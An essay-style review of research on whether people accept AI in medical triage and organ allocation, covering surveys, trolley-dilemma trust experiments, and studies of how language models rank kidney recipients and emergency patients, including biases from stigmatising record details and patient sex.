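People are more accepting when researchers ask about a health service's policy. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 British adults online. Of these, 69.2% found AI in liver allocation acceptable and 61.6% agreed that AI would dehumanise healthcare, so at least 30.8% held both views.

Expecting dehumanisation was the strongest measured predictor of finding AI unacceptable. Yet when participants divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy and the least to empathy. Most thought AI would be less biased than people (82.0%) but less likely to consider the nuances of a case (73.3%).

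The approval partly reflects how the researchers asked. They deliberately left out any comparison with a human, because earlier studies had found that people prefer humans when offered both. 87.2% of respondents wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI. Even if every opponent of AI wanted this, at least four-fifths of its supporters must have wanted it too. So the survey gives little support for letting AI decide alone.

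The survey also asked half the participants which factors an AI should consider when ranking patients, and the other half which factors a committee should consider. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Most people in each wanted to give priority to patients who were in more urgent need, were younger or would gain more life-years. Someone who objects to the British score's five-year limit would therefore still object if doctors ranked the patients but kept the limit.

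Of the respondents, 10.5% agreed that the use of AI would make them less likely to donate their organs. If donations fell by that much, there would be about 90 fewer liver transplants a year in the United Kingdom. But the 10.5% represents only about 18 people, and some of them might not have donated anyway.

Rolison and colleagues measured how much better a program has to be before people accept it. They asked 300 British residents to imagine centres that decide who waits longest for treatments such as physiotherapy. Either human staff or a computer program ran each centre, and an independent panel had given it one to five stars on each of four qualities. Participants rated on a five-point scale how appropriate it was for each centre to make these decisions.

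| Change | Effect on the rating |
| --- | --- |
| Human staff instead of a program | +0.31 |
| One more star for avoiding errors | +0.40 |
| One more star for avoiding bias | +0.31 |
| One more star for flexible thinking and communication | +0.22 |
| One more star for emotional sensitivity | +0.14 |

An advantage of less than one star in avoiding errors could offset people's preference for a human over a program, but an advantage in emotional sensitivity would have to be more than two stars. In a further study, 153 people compared a program with human staff. They slightly preferred the staff when the two performed equally, but preferred the program when it was better at avoiding errors, avoiding bias or thinking flexibly.

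This seems to conflict with Longoni and colleagues' finding that participants preferred a doctor even when the computer was better. A plausible reason is that those participants were thinking about their own care, while the people asked about livers and waiting lists were judging how a service should treat patients in general. Longoni and colleagues also found less resistance when the patient was an average person. If this is right, most people could sincerely support a scoring system, and some of them could still object when it ranked them.

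### Which uses the public accepts

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses of AI people would reject. They asked 589 Americans to each rate 12 of 100 uses. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons received the lowest rating, 1.31 on a seven-point scale. Letting it set criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85. Using AI to triage emergency patients scored 3.75, just below the neutral point of 4.

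Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use. For uses by organisations, the average rating was close to

5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*

where the letters are the shares of people who called the use risky (*R*), beneficial (*B*), dishonest (*D*), unnatural (*U*) or a way of reducing accountability (*A*). For emergency triage the shares were 68%, 39%, 11%, 38% and 46%, so the formula gives about 3.5. If nobody thought it unnatural, the figure would rise to 4.5. Convincing everyone that it was beneficial would add only about 0.6, and the estimate for benefit is imprecise. A hospital that answers critics only with evidence of better outcomes may therefore be leaving much of their objection untouched.

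Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. Some of this relationship is probably circular, because the same people rated both the qualities and acceptability, and someone who dislikes a use may call it risky for that reason. When the researchers corrected for this by giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 46.6%.

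Trust in doctors may also affect whether people accept automated decisions. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 people in a representative Dutch panel. On a seven-point scale, people agreed more that further automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (4.82) than that it would be helpful (3.51) or fairer (3.10). The best predictor of expecting it to be fairer was confidence that doctors can tell AI-generated content from human content.

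The researchers treat this confidence as a sign of trust in human oversight. That is a reasonable guess, but recognising AI-written text is a different skill from noticing a wrong triage score. The link is also small. People who were 1.5 points more confident in doctors rated fairness only about 0.2 points higher, and we can't tell from the survey whether one caused the other.

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

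A machine's apparent lack of mind can also reduce people's anger at it or its owner. Rolison and colleagues cite experiments by Bigman and others in which people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Participants attributed prejudiced motives to the person but not to the algorithm. Rolison and colleagues also cite research finding that people are less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased if an algorithm produced it.

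This fits with the dislike of machines as deciders. People may think that a computer without feelings can neither care about a patient nor despise one. They could then object to a computer making a decision but be less angry at it than at a person when the decision turns out to be discriminatory.

The lower outrage is a poor guide to how much harm a system does. In simulated triage, SOFA put Black patients at a disadvantage without anyone needing to be prejudiced, and the absence of prejudice would not have helped a patient who lost a ventilator. A hospital could even reduce public anger about an unfair policy by having software apply it.

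### From imagined cases to a clinic

Most of this evidence comes from people with nothing at stake. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12.4% on experiments within surveys. Bigman and Gray's participants typically earned 30 cents for judging a stranger's case, and the researchers acknowledge that people might object more, or less, if their own child were the patient. The forecasting experiments did pay people for accuracy, but losing a bonus is much less serious than being denied a liver transplant.

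It is also hard to know how attitudes will change as these systems spread. Kramer and colleagues found that people preferred computers more for the kinds of decision they had already heard of computers making. In another experiment, 177 people read a short article about kidney exchange, and their preferences moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it, though people may also use AI because they already accept it.

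Experience had the opposite effect in the forecasting experiments, probably because participants saw the right answer after each forecast. A patient whom a score places low on a list seldom learns whether a doctor would have done better. Familiarity could therefore make a score more acceptable for years, until one publicised mistake reduces acceptance as those 15 forecasts did in the laboratory.

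Patients also usually cannot act on the preference these studies measure. Nobody on the British liver list can choose to have a doctor rank them instead. Patients can complain, campaign, refuse to donate or vote for a politician who promises to scrap the score, but an acceptability rating does not show how many would. Real anger is also hard to interpret. Keith Magnuson learned about the AI only after repeated refusals under Medicare's trial, so he may have been angry about the refusals and the secrecy as well as the machine.

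A transplant service could separate these causes without deceiving anyone. Both the score and a surgeon play a part in the British scheme, so a letter to patients could truthfully emphasise either. The service could send each patient one of the two versions at random and count the complaints and requests for review. If the letter about the score led to no more complaints or requests than the letter about the surgeon, the preference for human deciders would probably matter less in practice than the experiments suggest.

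## Experiments on machines that sacrifice some people to save more

A patient who is angry at a score may object to a machine deciding, or to the rule it applies. The experiments described so far mostly kept the decision the same and changed who made it. Other experiments also vary the decision, usually by asking whether to harm one person to save several. Psychologists call harming the one person a utilitarian choice, because it accepts harm to some people for a better total outcome.

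### How people judge humans who would make the sacrifice

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016), participants learned about one person who would push the stranger and another who would not. They then imagined sending each person up to 30 cents. The researchers would multiply the money, and the recipient would decide how much to return, so sending it made sense only if the recipient was trustworthy. Participants said they would send 63% of the money to the person who refused to push and 40% to the one who would push. In a later experiment with real money, the figures were 59% and 40%.

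Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves sent about as much to the person who refused as to the one who agreed with them, which suggests that agreement alone doesn't explain whom people trust.

The result depends heavily on how the victim dies. In the switch dilemma, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In an experiment with 740 people, 70% of those who read the footbridge dilemma preferred a partner who refused the sacrifice, but 64% of those who read the switch dilemma preferred one who would make it. The number of deaths is the same in both. According to Everett and colleagues, the preferences differ because pushing uses the stranger's body as a tool, while the worker on the side track dies as a side effect.

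The footbridge result seems fairly solid. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But the pattern is not universal, as the switch dilemma shows and as the title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) acknowledges. ("Deontologists" here are people who refuse to do harm even for a better total.)

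### What people expect of robots

People seem to judge robots by a different standard than humans. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues in which a human or a robot could kill one person to save five. Participants blamed the human more for killing the one than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either. They also thought it was more morally wrong for the human to act than to do nothing, and the opposite for the robot.

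Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in Japan and the United States blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. But the robot's appearance may matter. In a 2016 study by Malle and colleagues, people judged a human-shaped robot much as they judged a human.

In these dilemmas, saving more people always requires action, so participants may have wanted the robot to save the most lives, or just to act, since people build robots to do a job. Neither preference applies in every situation. In a 2022 study by Laakasuo and colleagues, participants judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force. When the nurse refused, they judged the robot no more harshly than the human, and sometimes less harshly.

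### One innocent fisherman or two drunken motorboaters

Sundvall and colleagues designed a dilemma in which the rescuer must act. Two drunken people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to rescue the fisherman or the pair, but not both. The researchers ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total, in Finland, the Czech Republic and several English-speaking countries. They also put the robot version in a public web survey in Finland, which about 19,000 people answered.

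In the first experiment, participants approved of the robot's decision about one point more, on a seven-point scale, when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the pair. For the human lifeguard the gap was 0.3 points and not significant. The web survey had no human lifeguard for comparison, but it also asked about an accident caused by a motor fault. These are the average ratings of how acceptable each rescue by the robot would be, from 1 to 7:

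| | Saves the fisherman | Saves the two motorboaters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The motorboaters were drunk | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Nobody was at fault | 4.93 | 5.10 |

When nobody was at fault, people hardly cared whether the robot saved two lives or one. That may be partly because everyone had first answered the question about the drunken pair. A later experiment randomly assigned people to versions where everyone or nobody was to blame, and its participants clearly preferred saving two. They also rated the robot's decision to save only one about half a point less acceptable than the same decision by a human.

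In another version, the fisherman was the drunk one, so saving him meant leaving two innocent people to drown. Participants rated this choice 0.7 points less acceptable from a robot than from a human, and a Czech repeat found a gap of 0.8. But when the researchers pooled their experiments, people judged robots and humans about equally for saving the innocent. People seem to hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever moral standard stands out in a case, often one other than the number of lives saved.

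This matters for medicine because survival scores don't depend on who is to blame for an illness. Participants in the kidney exchange experiment wanted heavy drinkers to have lower priority. People who share that view could object to a liver score, even if using it saved the most lives, for the same reason that the Finnish public objected to the robot.

### Advisers who recommend the sacrifice

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) varied both the adviser and the advice in four preregistered studies with 2,604 British participants. In the first study, 1,008 people read two dilemmas and advice from either human experts or AI systems. In one dilemma, smothering a crying baby would stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing people hiding in a cellar. In the other, someone could redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people to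 a room with one. When human and AI advisers gave the same advice, they gave identical reasons for it.

Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it again, and placed more blame on anyone who followed its advice. They also trusted advisers less for recommending a sacrifice like the baby's, where the death is the means of saving the others, but more for recommending one like the redirected gas. Much of this reflected whether participants agreed with the advice. After Myers and Everett adjusted for that agreement, participants had less trust in advisers who recommended the sacrifice in both types of dilemma.

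The second study, with 1,030 people, added choices between helping more strangers and helping someone close. For example, a man could either give his savings to a malaria charity that would save many children or help buy a guide dog for his son's classmate. Participants again trusted AI less than humans, and trusted utilitarian advisers less than others. In the choices about helping, disagreement with the advice explained the distrust of utilitarian advisers, since only 22% of participants favoured helping the strangers. In the choices about killing, some distrust remained after accounting for disagreement, and it was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI.

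The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary from the research project, states that people trust AI advisers less than humans "particularly" when their advice is utilitarian. This overstates the data, because recommending the sacrifice did not reduce trust in the AI significantly more than trust in a human in either of the first two studies. People distrust an AI that recommends killing the baby for two separate reasons, their dislike of machines as moral advisers and their dislike of the advice.

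The other two studies hid who the advisers were. In the larger one, 377 people read about a man who must kill one colleague to stop a bomb. They saw four advisers:

- One always recommended the killing.
- One never did.
- One recommended it only when it would save about 1,000 people instead of five.
- One recommended it only when a woman had to make the choice instead of a man.

When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants chose the one who always recommended killing, about twice what guessing would produce. They most often identified the adviser who never recommended killing as the human, and they trusted that adviser most. They put less trust in the adviser who responded to the larger number, although they agreed with these two advisers about equally. The smaller study, with 189 people, had no adviser who always recommended killing, and participants thought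 the one who changed its advice for an irrelevant reason was most likely to be the AI.

However, Sundvall and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Starr and others in which people found a robot adviser more trustworthy when it recommended the sacrifice in a version of the trolley dilemma. Myers and Everett's participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but their average trust in the AI advisers was still above the midpoint of the scale.

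### Why people expect calculation and distrust it

People expect machines to calculate, sometimes blame them for not doing so, and trust them less when they do. These reactions can coexist because people can predict a behavior without approving of it. People may expect a debt collector to be ruthless and trust the collector less for that reason.

The blame is harder to reconcile with the distrust, though the different dilemmas used in the studies partly explain the conflict. Malle's participants generally thought the sacrifice was permissible, whereas distrust is clearest when someone uses the victim as a means of saving others. People can also want a sacrifice made without wanting advice from whoever is willing to make it.

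Everett and colleagues think people treat a choice as a sign of character. In a conversation with Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the worry that someone who judges only by consequences "might decide to break the rule in my interaction with you" (*Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Edge).

Two of the experiments test this idea on humans. In one, some of the people who would push the stranger said the decision was very difficult, and others said it was very easy. Participants thought the people who found it difficult were more moral, though both groups made the same choice, so participants must have been judging the person as well as the act. But they did not send significantly more money to the people who found it difficult.

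The other experiment described a trapped soldier who begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. Participants sent 64% of their money to a partner who would kill him out of mercy, and 51% when the partner would refuse. So they weren't just rewarding people who follow a rule against killing, and may have wanted a partner who respects other people's wishes. They still rated the person who refused as more moral, so people can trust someone more without considering them more moral.

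This explanation fits machines less well. If people think a machine has no character, its advice should affect their trust less than a human's does. The second study by Myers and Everett found this for killing, but the first found no clear difference. Myers and Everett also suggest that people might penalise an AI less because they already expect it to be utilitarian, so its utilitarian advice reveals little about it.

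They also suggest that this expectation is part of why people dislike machines making moral decisions. However, participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both refused the sacrifice. Agreeing with an AI also did less than agreeing with a human to make participants expect to agree again, so they seemed to treat the AI's good advice as a fluke.

If character is the problem, a warmer manner might help. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave its view on a moral dilemma.

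Warmth alone made little difference to whether people thought the chatbot had moral feelings. It tended to increase trust when the stakes were low, but when lives were at stake, people attributed more moral feeling to the formal chatbot, particularly if it recommended the sacrifice. They also attributed slightly more moral feeling to chatbots that accepted the sacrifice than to those that refused. Zhang suggests they may have seen the choice as concern for saving lives. If so, people do infer character from a machine's choice, but they don't always infer coldness. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, so these findings may not apply to other groups.

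The character people want also depends on the job. Myers and Everett cite research in which people who put the general good above their own friends and family seemed worse as friends but better as political leaders. In a study across 22 countries during the pandemic, people trusted leaders more when they favoured sending medicine wherever it would do the most good, and less when they endorsed harming some people to benefit others. A transplant service is more like a leader than a friend, so people may accept impartial calculation from it that they would dislike in someone close to them.

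### How triage differs from a trolley dilemma

Most triage does not harm one patient as a means of saving another. When doctors use a score to allocate a liver, a patient who doesn't receive it may die of liver disease, but that death is not what saves the recipient. The choice is more like deciding which of two boats to rescue than pushing a stranger off a bridge, so people would probably distrust a transplant score less than the footbridge results suggest. Taking a ventilator from a patient who is already using it is closer to the footbridge case. Emanuel and colleagues would allow this, and German law prohibited it until 2025.

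The dilemmas also remove uncertainty. Suppose pushing the stranger has a probability *p* of stopping the trolley. The expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − *p*) after a push and 5 otherwise, so pushing saves lives on average only if *p* is above 20%. In the story, *p* is 100%, but a participant who doubts that a body can stop a trolley could refuse on purely statistical grounds. Researchers would then mistake doubt that the push would work for an objection to minimizing deaths. Real patients have better reasons for doubt. For example, the SOFA score did little better than chance at predicting which Covid patients on ventilators would survive.

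In the dilemmas, one agent makes a single choice, with no law, budget or appeal. A hospital score applies a rule chosen by a committee or company to thousands of people, so patients may judge the institution's character by the score's decisions. They may readily suspect an insurer of trying to save money. The British liver committee rejected the version of its score with the most patient-years, which a patient could take as evidence that the committee cares about more than the total.

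## What language models choose when asked who should be treated

The scores in the earlier cases rank patients by a stated aim, such as five-year survival benefit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no written formula for choosing between patients. They learn from text and from further training by their developers, so researchers have to infer their priorities from their choices. Those choices follow no single principle, although people tend to expect an AI adviser to save the most lives even if some people are sacrificed. Some models have given drinking habits more weight than a 40-year difference in age, while others have not counted smoking against a patient when most people would.

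*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that emergency departments are starting to test chatbots for prioritising patients. The experiments below used past or imaginary cases, so they did not affect anyone's treatment.

### One kidney and two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini and two of DeepSeek. In one experiment, the descriptions gave only each patient's age, drinks per day and number of dependants. Each model went through the 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The researchers compared the models' choices with those people had made for the same pairs in earlier research.

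Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They were less consistent about dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the patient with fewer. GPT-4o agreed with people when only dependants differed, but in every run it gave the kidney to an 18-year-old with no dependants over a 32-year-old with two.

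Another experiment used the eight imaginary patients from the kidney exchange study, who differed in age, drinking and history of cancer. The 289 people in that study, who compared all 28 possible pairs, gave more weight to age than to drinking. Many of the models did the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, so they would choose a 70-year-old with a history of cancer who rarely drank over a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

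These models ranked patients roughly one trait at a time, considering a second trait only when patients were the same on the first. People made more compromises, and might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. However, each trait had only two extreme values, so the experiment can't show whether a model that puts drinking first would still do so if the patients differed by only one drink a month.

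The models' priorities also depended on details of the test that should not matter. When the researchers removed the models' access to their own earlier answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. In the other experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in six of the 14 pairs when the pairs came in a different order, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in five when the two patients' descriptions swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choice. It is therefore misleading to describe most of these models as having fixed values.

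The models disagreed with people most in cases designed to be controversial. When one patient was better on every trait, over 90% of people usually agreed on whom to treat, and the models agreed with them. When the traits conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Much the same disagreement, over how to weigh life-years against waiting time, helped defeat the American LYFT formula.

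Some news outlets misreported who took part in this study. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) and Montor's *Greffe de rein, l'IA ne tranche pas comme les médecins* (2026) contrasted the chatbots with doctors. The participants had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), an announcement from Penn State University, whose researchers led the study. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models disagree with transplant doctors.

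### Coin flips and further training

Answers varied much more between people than within any one model. Across the 14 pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the human majority, while the share of a model's answers that went against its own majority ranged from 0.2% to 6%, depending on the model.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the pairs, while the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often of the models, but still much less than people did. Changing the option's wording to "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The first three wordings come from McElfresh and colleagues, who had used such rules to explain when people decline to choose.

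Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 30 choices from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested whether four smaller open models could predict the same people's next ten choices. These are the results for the model that did best, and for a decision tree, which is a simple chain of yes-or-no questions:

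| Correct predictions | Must choose a patient | May flip a coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B before fine-tuning | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 14B after fine-tuning | 77% | 66% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 64% |

Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were for pairs where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made.

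The errors may come as much from the data as from the models, though the researchers take them as evidence that the models cannot learn people's subtler preferences. The models were not told whose choice they were predicting, so if two people disagreed about the same pair, no model could be right about both. A decision tree did no better, which suggests that much of the error comes from disagreement among the 132 people.

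### Responsible, but not penalised

Three of the same researchers later tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a different kind of case in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They ran seven of the models both with and without "reasoning", in which the model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 versions.

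Each case describes two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that Patient B drank heavily, abused drugs, smoked or ate badly. In one set of cases, the doctor gives the kidney to Patient A because of B's habit, and the model rates how responsible B is for the habit, the illness and not getting the kidney. In another set, the model chooses who gets the kidney or leaves it to chance. In these cases, B has given up the habit, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same chance of recovery and life expectancy as A.

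| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is responsible for the habit (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| B is responsible for the illness (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| Gives the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

The paper's title refers to the gap between the first three rows and the last. The models blame Patient B about as much as people do, especially with reasoning. But most of them leave the choice to chance, whereas two-thirds of people give the kidney to A. The models also agreed more strongly than people that deciding on the basis of B's habit would be unfair (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

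Blaming someone for an illness is consistent with giving them an equal chance of treatment, although the name may suggest hypocrisy. An emergency doctor may think a reckless driver caused a crash and still treat the driver first if the driver is worst hurt. Hosseini and colleagues agree that the models are consistent and follow a different principle from most people. Before leaving the choice to chance, the models mostly wrote that B was responsible but set this aside as a matter of fairness. This fits the researchers' explanation, although the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

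Both patients would do equally well with the kidney, so comparing outcomes doesn't favour either. Giving it to A therefore means judging what B deserves. The models' usual answer is close to the lottery that Emanuel and colleagues recommended for Covid patients with similar chances. A model that agreed with the public would have to penalise B for a habit that no longer affects the result.

What the patient knew also affected the models' choices more than people's. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to A in 37.4% of cases when B knew the habit could damage the kidneys, and in 12.6% when B had no easy way to learn this. People's answers hardly changed. The models' choices were similar when B had received false advice and when B had never known of the risk, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

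Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% of people. Some models' choices also depended on the reason for considering a habit. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always left the choice to chance in the kidney and lung cancer versions, but chose the non-smoker 85% of the time in a version about hip surgery, where smoking raises the risk of infection. Averaged over all the models, though, the difference between the three kinds of treatment was not significant.

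Models would not flip a coin in the earlier study but preferred chance in the later one. Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings in the later study, including "flip a coin", and the preference for chance remained. They think the results differ because the earlier pairs differed in age or other traits that a model could treat as a reason, while the later patients differ only in a habit that most models do not treat as a reason. That is plausible, but the models changed too, and only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies. Giving the original 14 pairs to the newer models would show how much of the difference is due to the cases.

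### One detail in an emergency record

Kidney dilemmas have no correct answer, but some emergency triage decisions do, because records show which patient later got worse. Philip Jarrett and colleagues used such records in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. They paired patients from emergency departments in California and Massachusetts who had looked equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. They then asked three open models which patient should be treated first.

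UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), an announcement from the lead researchers' university, reports that with only neutral clinical facts, all three models did well above chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate. The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to that patient's record, for a total of 221,556 comparisons. Alexander reports that calling the patient a frequent visitor turned a model's choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both figures are the worst results for any model and hospital, not averages. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

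Stigmatising wording disadvantaged patients more than neutral wording did, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the examples change the facts as well as the tone. For instance, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe different medical situations. A fairer test of wording would describe the same heroin use in neutral terms.

The researchers also chose which details to add, so those details could not help predict who would get worse in the experiment, though they might among real patients. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same symptoms, a well-calibrated model should rank them slightly lower, and this test would count that as an error. A hospital could check by comparing the outcomes of frequent visitors with those of equally ill patients who rarely come in. Even if the model were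 right on average, a frequent visitor who was dying could still object to being ranked lower because of what happened to other frequent visitors.

Patients' sex affected triage in a separate experiment. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and changed only the patient's age and sex. The table shows how often the models sent younger patients to an emergency department.

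| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

At 65 the difference disappeared. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that is most common in women of childbearing age. For men, they still considered a tumour or another growth possible.

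This is a statistical mistake as well as an unfair one, if the dangerous causes are about as likely in both sexes. Suppose a young woman has a 60% chance of this condition and a 10% chance of a tumour, while a young man has a 15% chance of the condition and the same 10% chance of a tumour. Their most likely diagnoses may differ, but their chance of a tumour is the same, so it gives no reason to treat the man as more urgent. Expected-outcome maximisation would weigh each possible cause by its probability and its harm, whereas these models seem to have used only the most likely one. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) also found discriminatory triage when it varied 32 details about patients.

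### Agreeing with people who disagree

The kidney studies compare models' answers with people's, but people disagree with each other. If 17% of answers go against the majority, a model that always gives the majority answer will match 83% of them. A model that chooses the less popular patient 17% of the time will match only about 72% (0.83² + 0.17², assuming the same split for every pair of patients). A model therefore cannot both match as many individual answers as possible and reproduce the disagreement among them.

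Dickerson and colleagues want models to reflect the disagreement among people. They worry that a single confident answer hides reasonable minority views and is harder to challenge. But if 83% of people would give a kidney to Patient A, and a system matched this by choosing someone else 17% of the time, Patient A would have good reason to complain when that happened. It seems better for a model to report the disagreement, for example by telling a committee that 83% of people would choose Patient A. The researchers recommend something similar, in which the model lists several possible recommendations and how common each is.

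People also disagree with themselves. Keswani and colleagues asked people about the same kidney patients on several occasions and found that some of their answers changed. If someone changes their answer for one pair of patients in ten between Monday and Friday, a model that perfectly copies Monday's answers will match only 90% of Friday's, and nobody should expect a model to do better than that. A model should ignore changes caused by tiredness or distraction and reflect those caused by a better argument, but the answers alone don't show which kind of change occurred.

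Human judgement is still useful as a standard. Where more than 90% of people agree on a pair, there would need to be a very good reason for a model to choose the other patient. On the controversial pairs, a low rate of agreement shows that a model differs from most of the people surveyed, but not that it has made a mistake. A transplant service would still have to decide what to aim for and justify that choice.

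### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude may reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but when it acts it should keep a strong default of respecting widely shared norms. If an argument seriously conflicts with those norms, Claude should treat the conflict as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. The constitution's criteria for legitimate uses of power include whether the process is fair, whether those in power are accountable and whether they act openly. That passage is mainly about people who try to seize or entrench power, but the same questions underlie patients' objections to who decides and how.

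Under OpenAI's Model Spec as of late 2025, by contrast, models were to pursue only goals that followed from their instructions and were not to make themselves enforcers of morality. On controversial questions, they were to describe the significant views fairly.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and the experiments above were not designed to test whether the models comply. The kidney studies required an answer in a fixed format, so models could not describe both sides. The constitution's appeal to shared norms also gives little guidance about the smoker. Two-thirds of people would give the kidney to the other patient, but on average people were close to neutral about whether doing so is unfair. Following the majority's choice and leaving the decision to chance could therefore both be defended as respecting what people think.

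## Does public outrage give a reason to depart from the best expected outcome?

Suppose a transplant service finds a rule that would save more years of life than its current one, but the public hates it. The service could adopt the rule anyway because it thinks the anger is mistaken. It could soften the rule because angry people may stop donating organs. Or it could treat the anger as a sign that the rule is faulty. Oregon faced a similar problem in 1990, when it ranked medical treatments by formula and then abandoned the ranking.

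### Anger as a mistake

Sunstein (2005), a legal scholar, argues that people often rely on moral heuristics, rules of thumb about right and wrong that can lead to errors. "Do not knowingly cause a death" is a good rule in daily life, but a government that followed it strictly could never build a road, since some drivers will die on any road.

In 2003, Koehler and Gershoff tested a heuristic about betrayal by asking people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car. Among 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, that choice would mean 200 deaths instead of 101. Participants preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk when no safety device was involved, so confusion about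 the numbers doesn't explain their choice. A hospital score could provoke the same reaction if it prevents many deaths but causes a few new ones.

People also tend to punish a company more for weighing lives against costs than for imposing a similar risk without doing the calculation. A committee that publishes its figures may therefore seem more callous than a doctor who makes the same choice and writes nothing down.

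In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named a related reaction the "rule of rescue", which *The rule of rescue* (2003) defines as the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. In a famous case from 1987, Oregon had just stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, when seven-year-old Coby Howard developed leukaemia and needed a bone marrow transplant. He died amid heavy publicity, as Bodenheimer (1997) recounts in *The Oregon Health Plan*.

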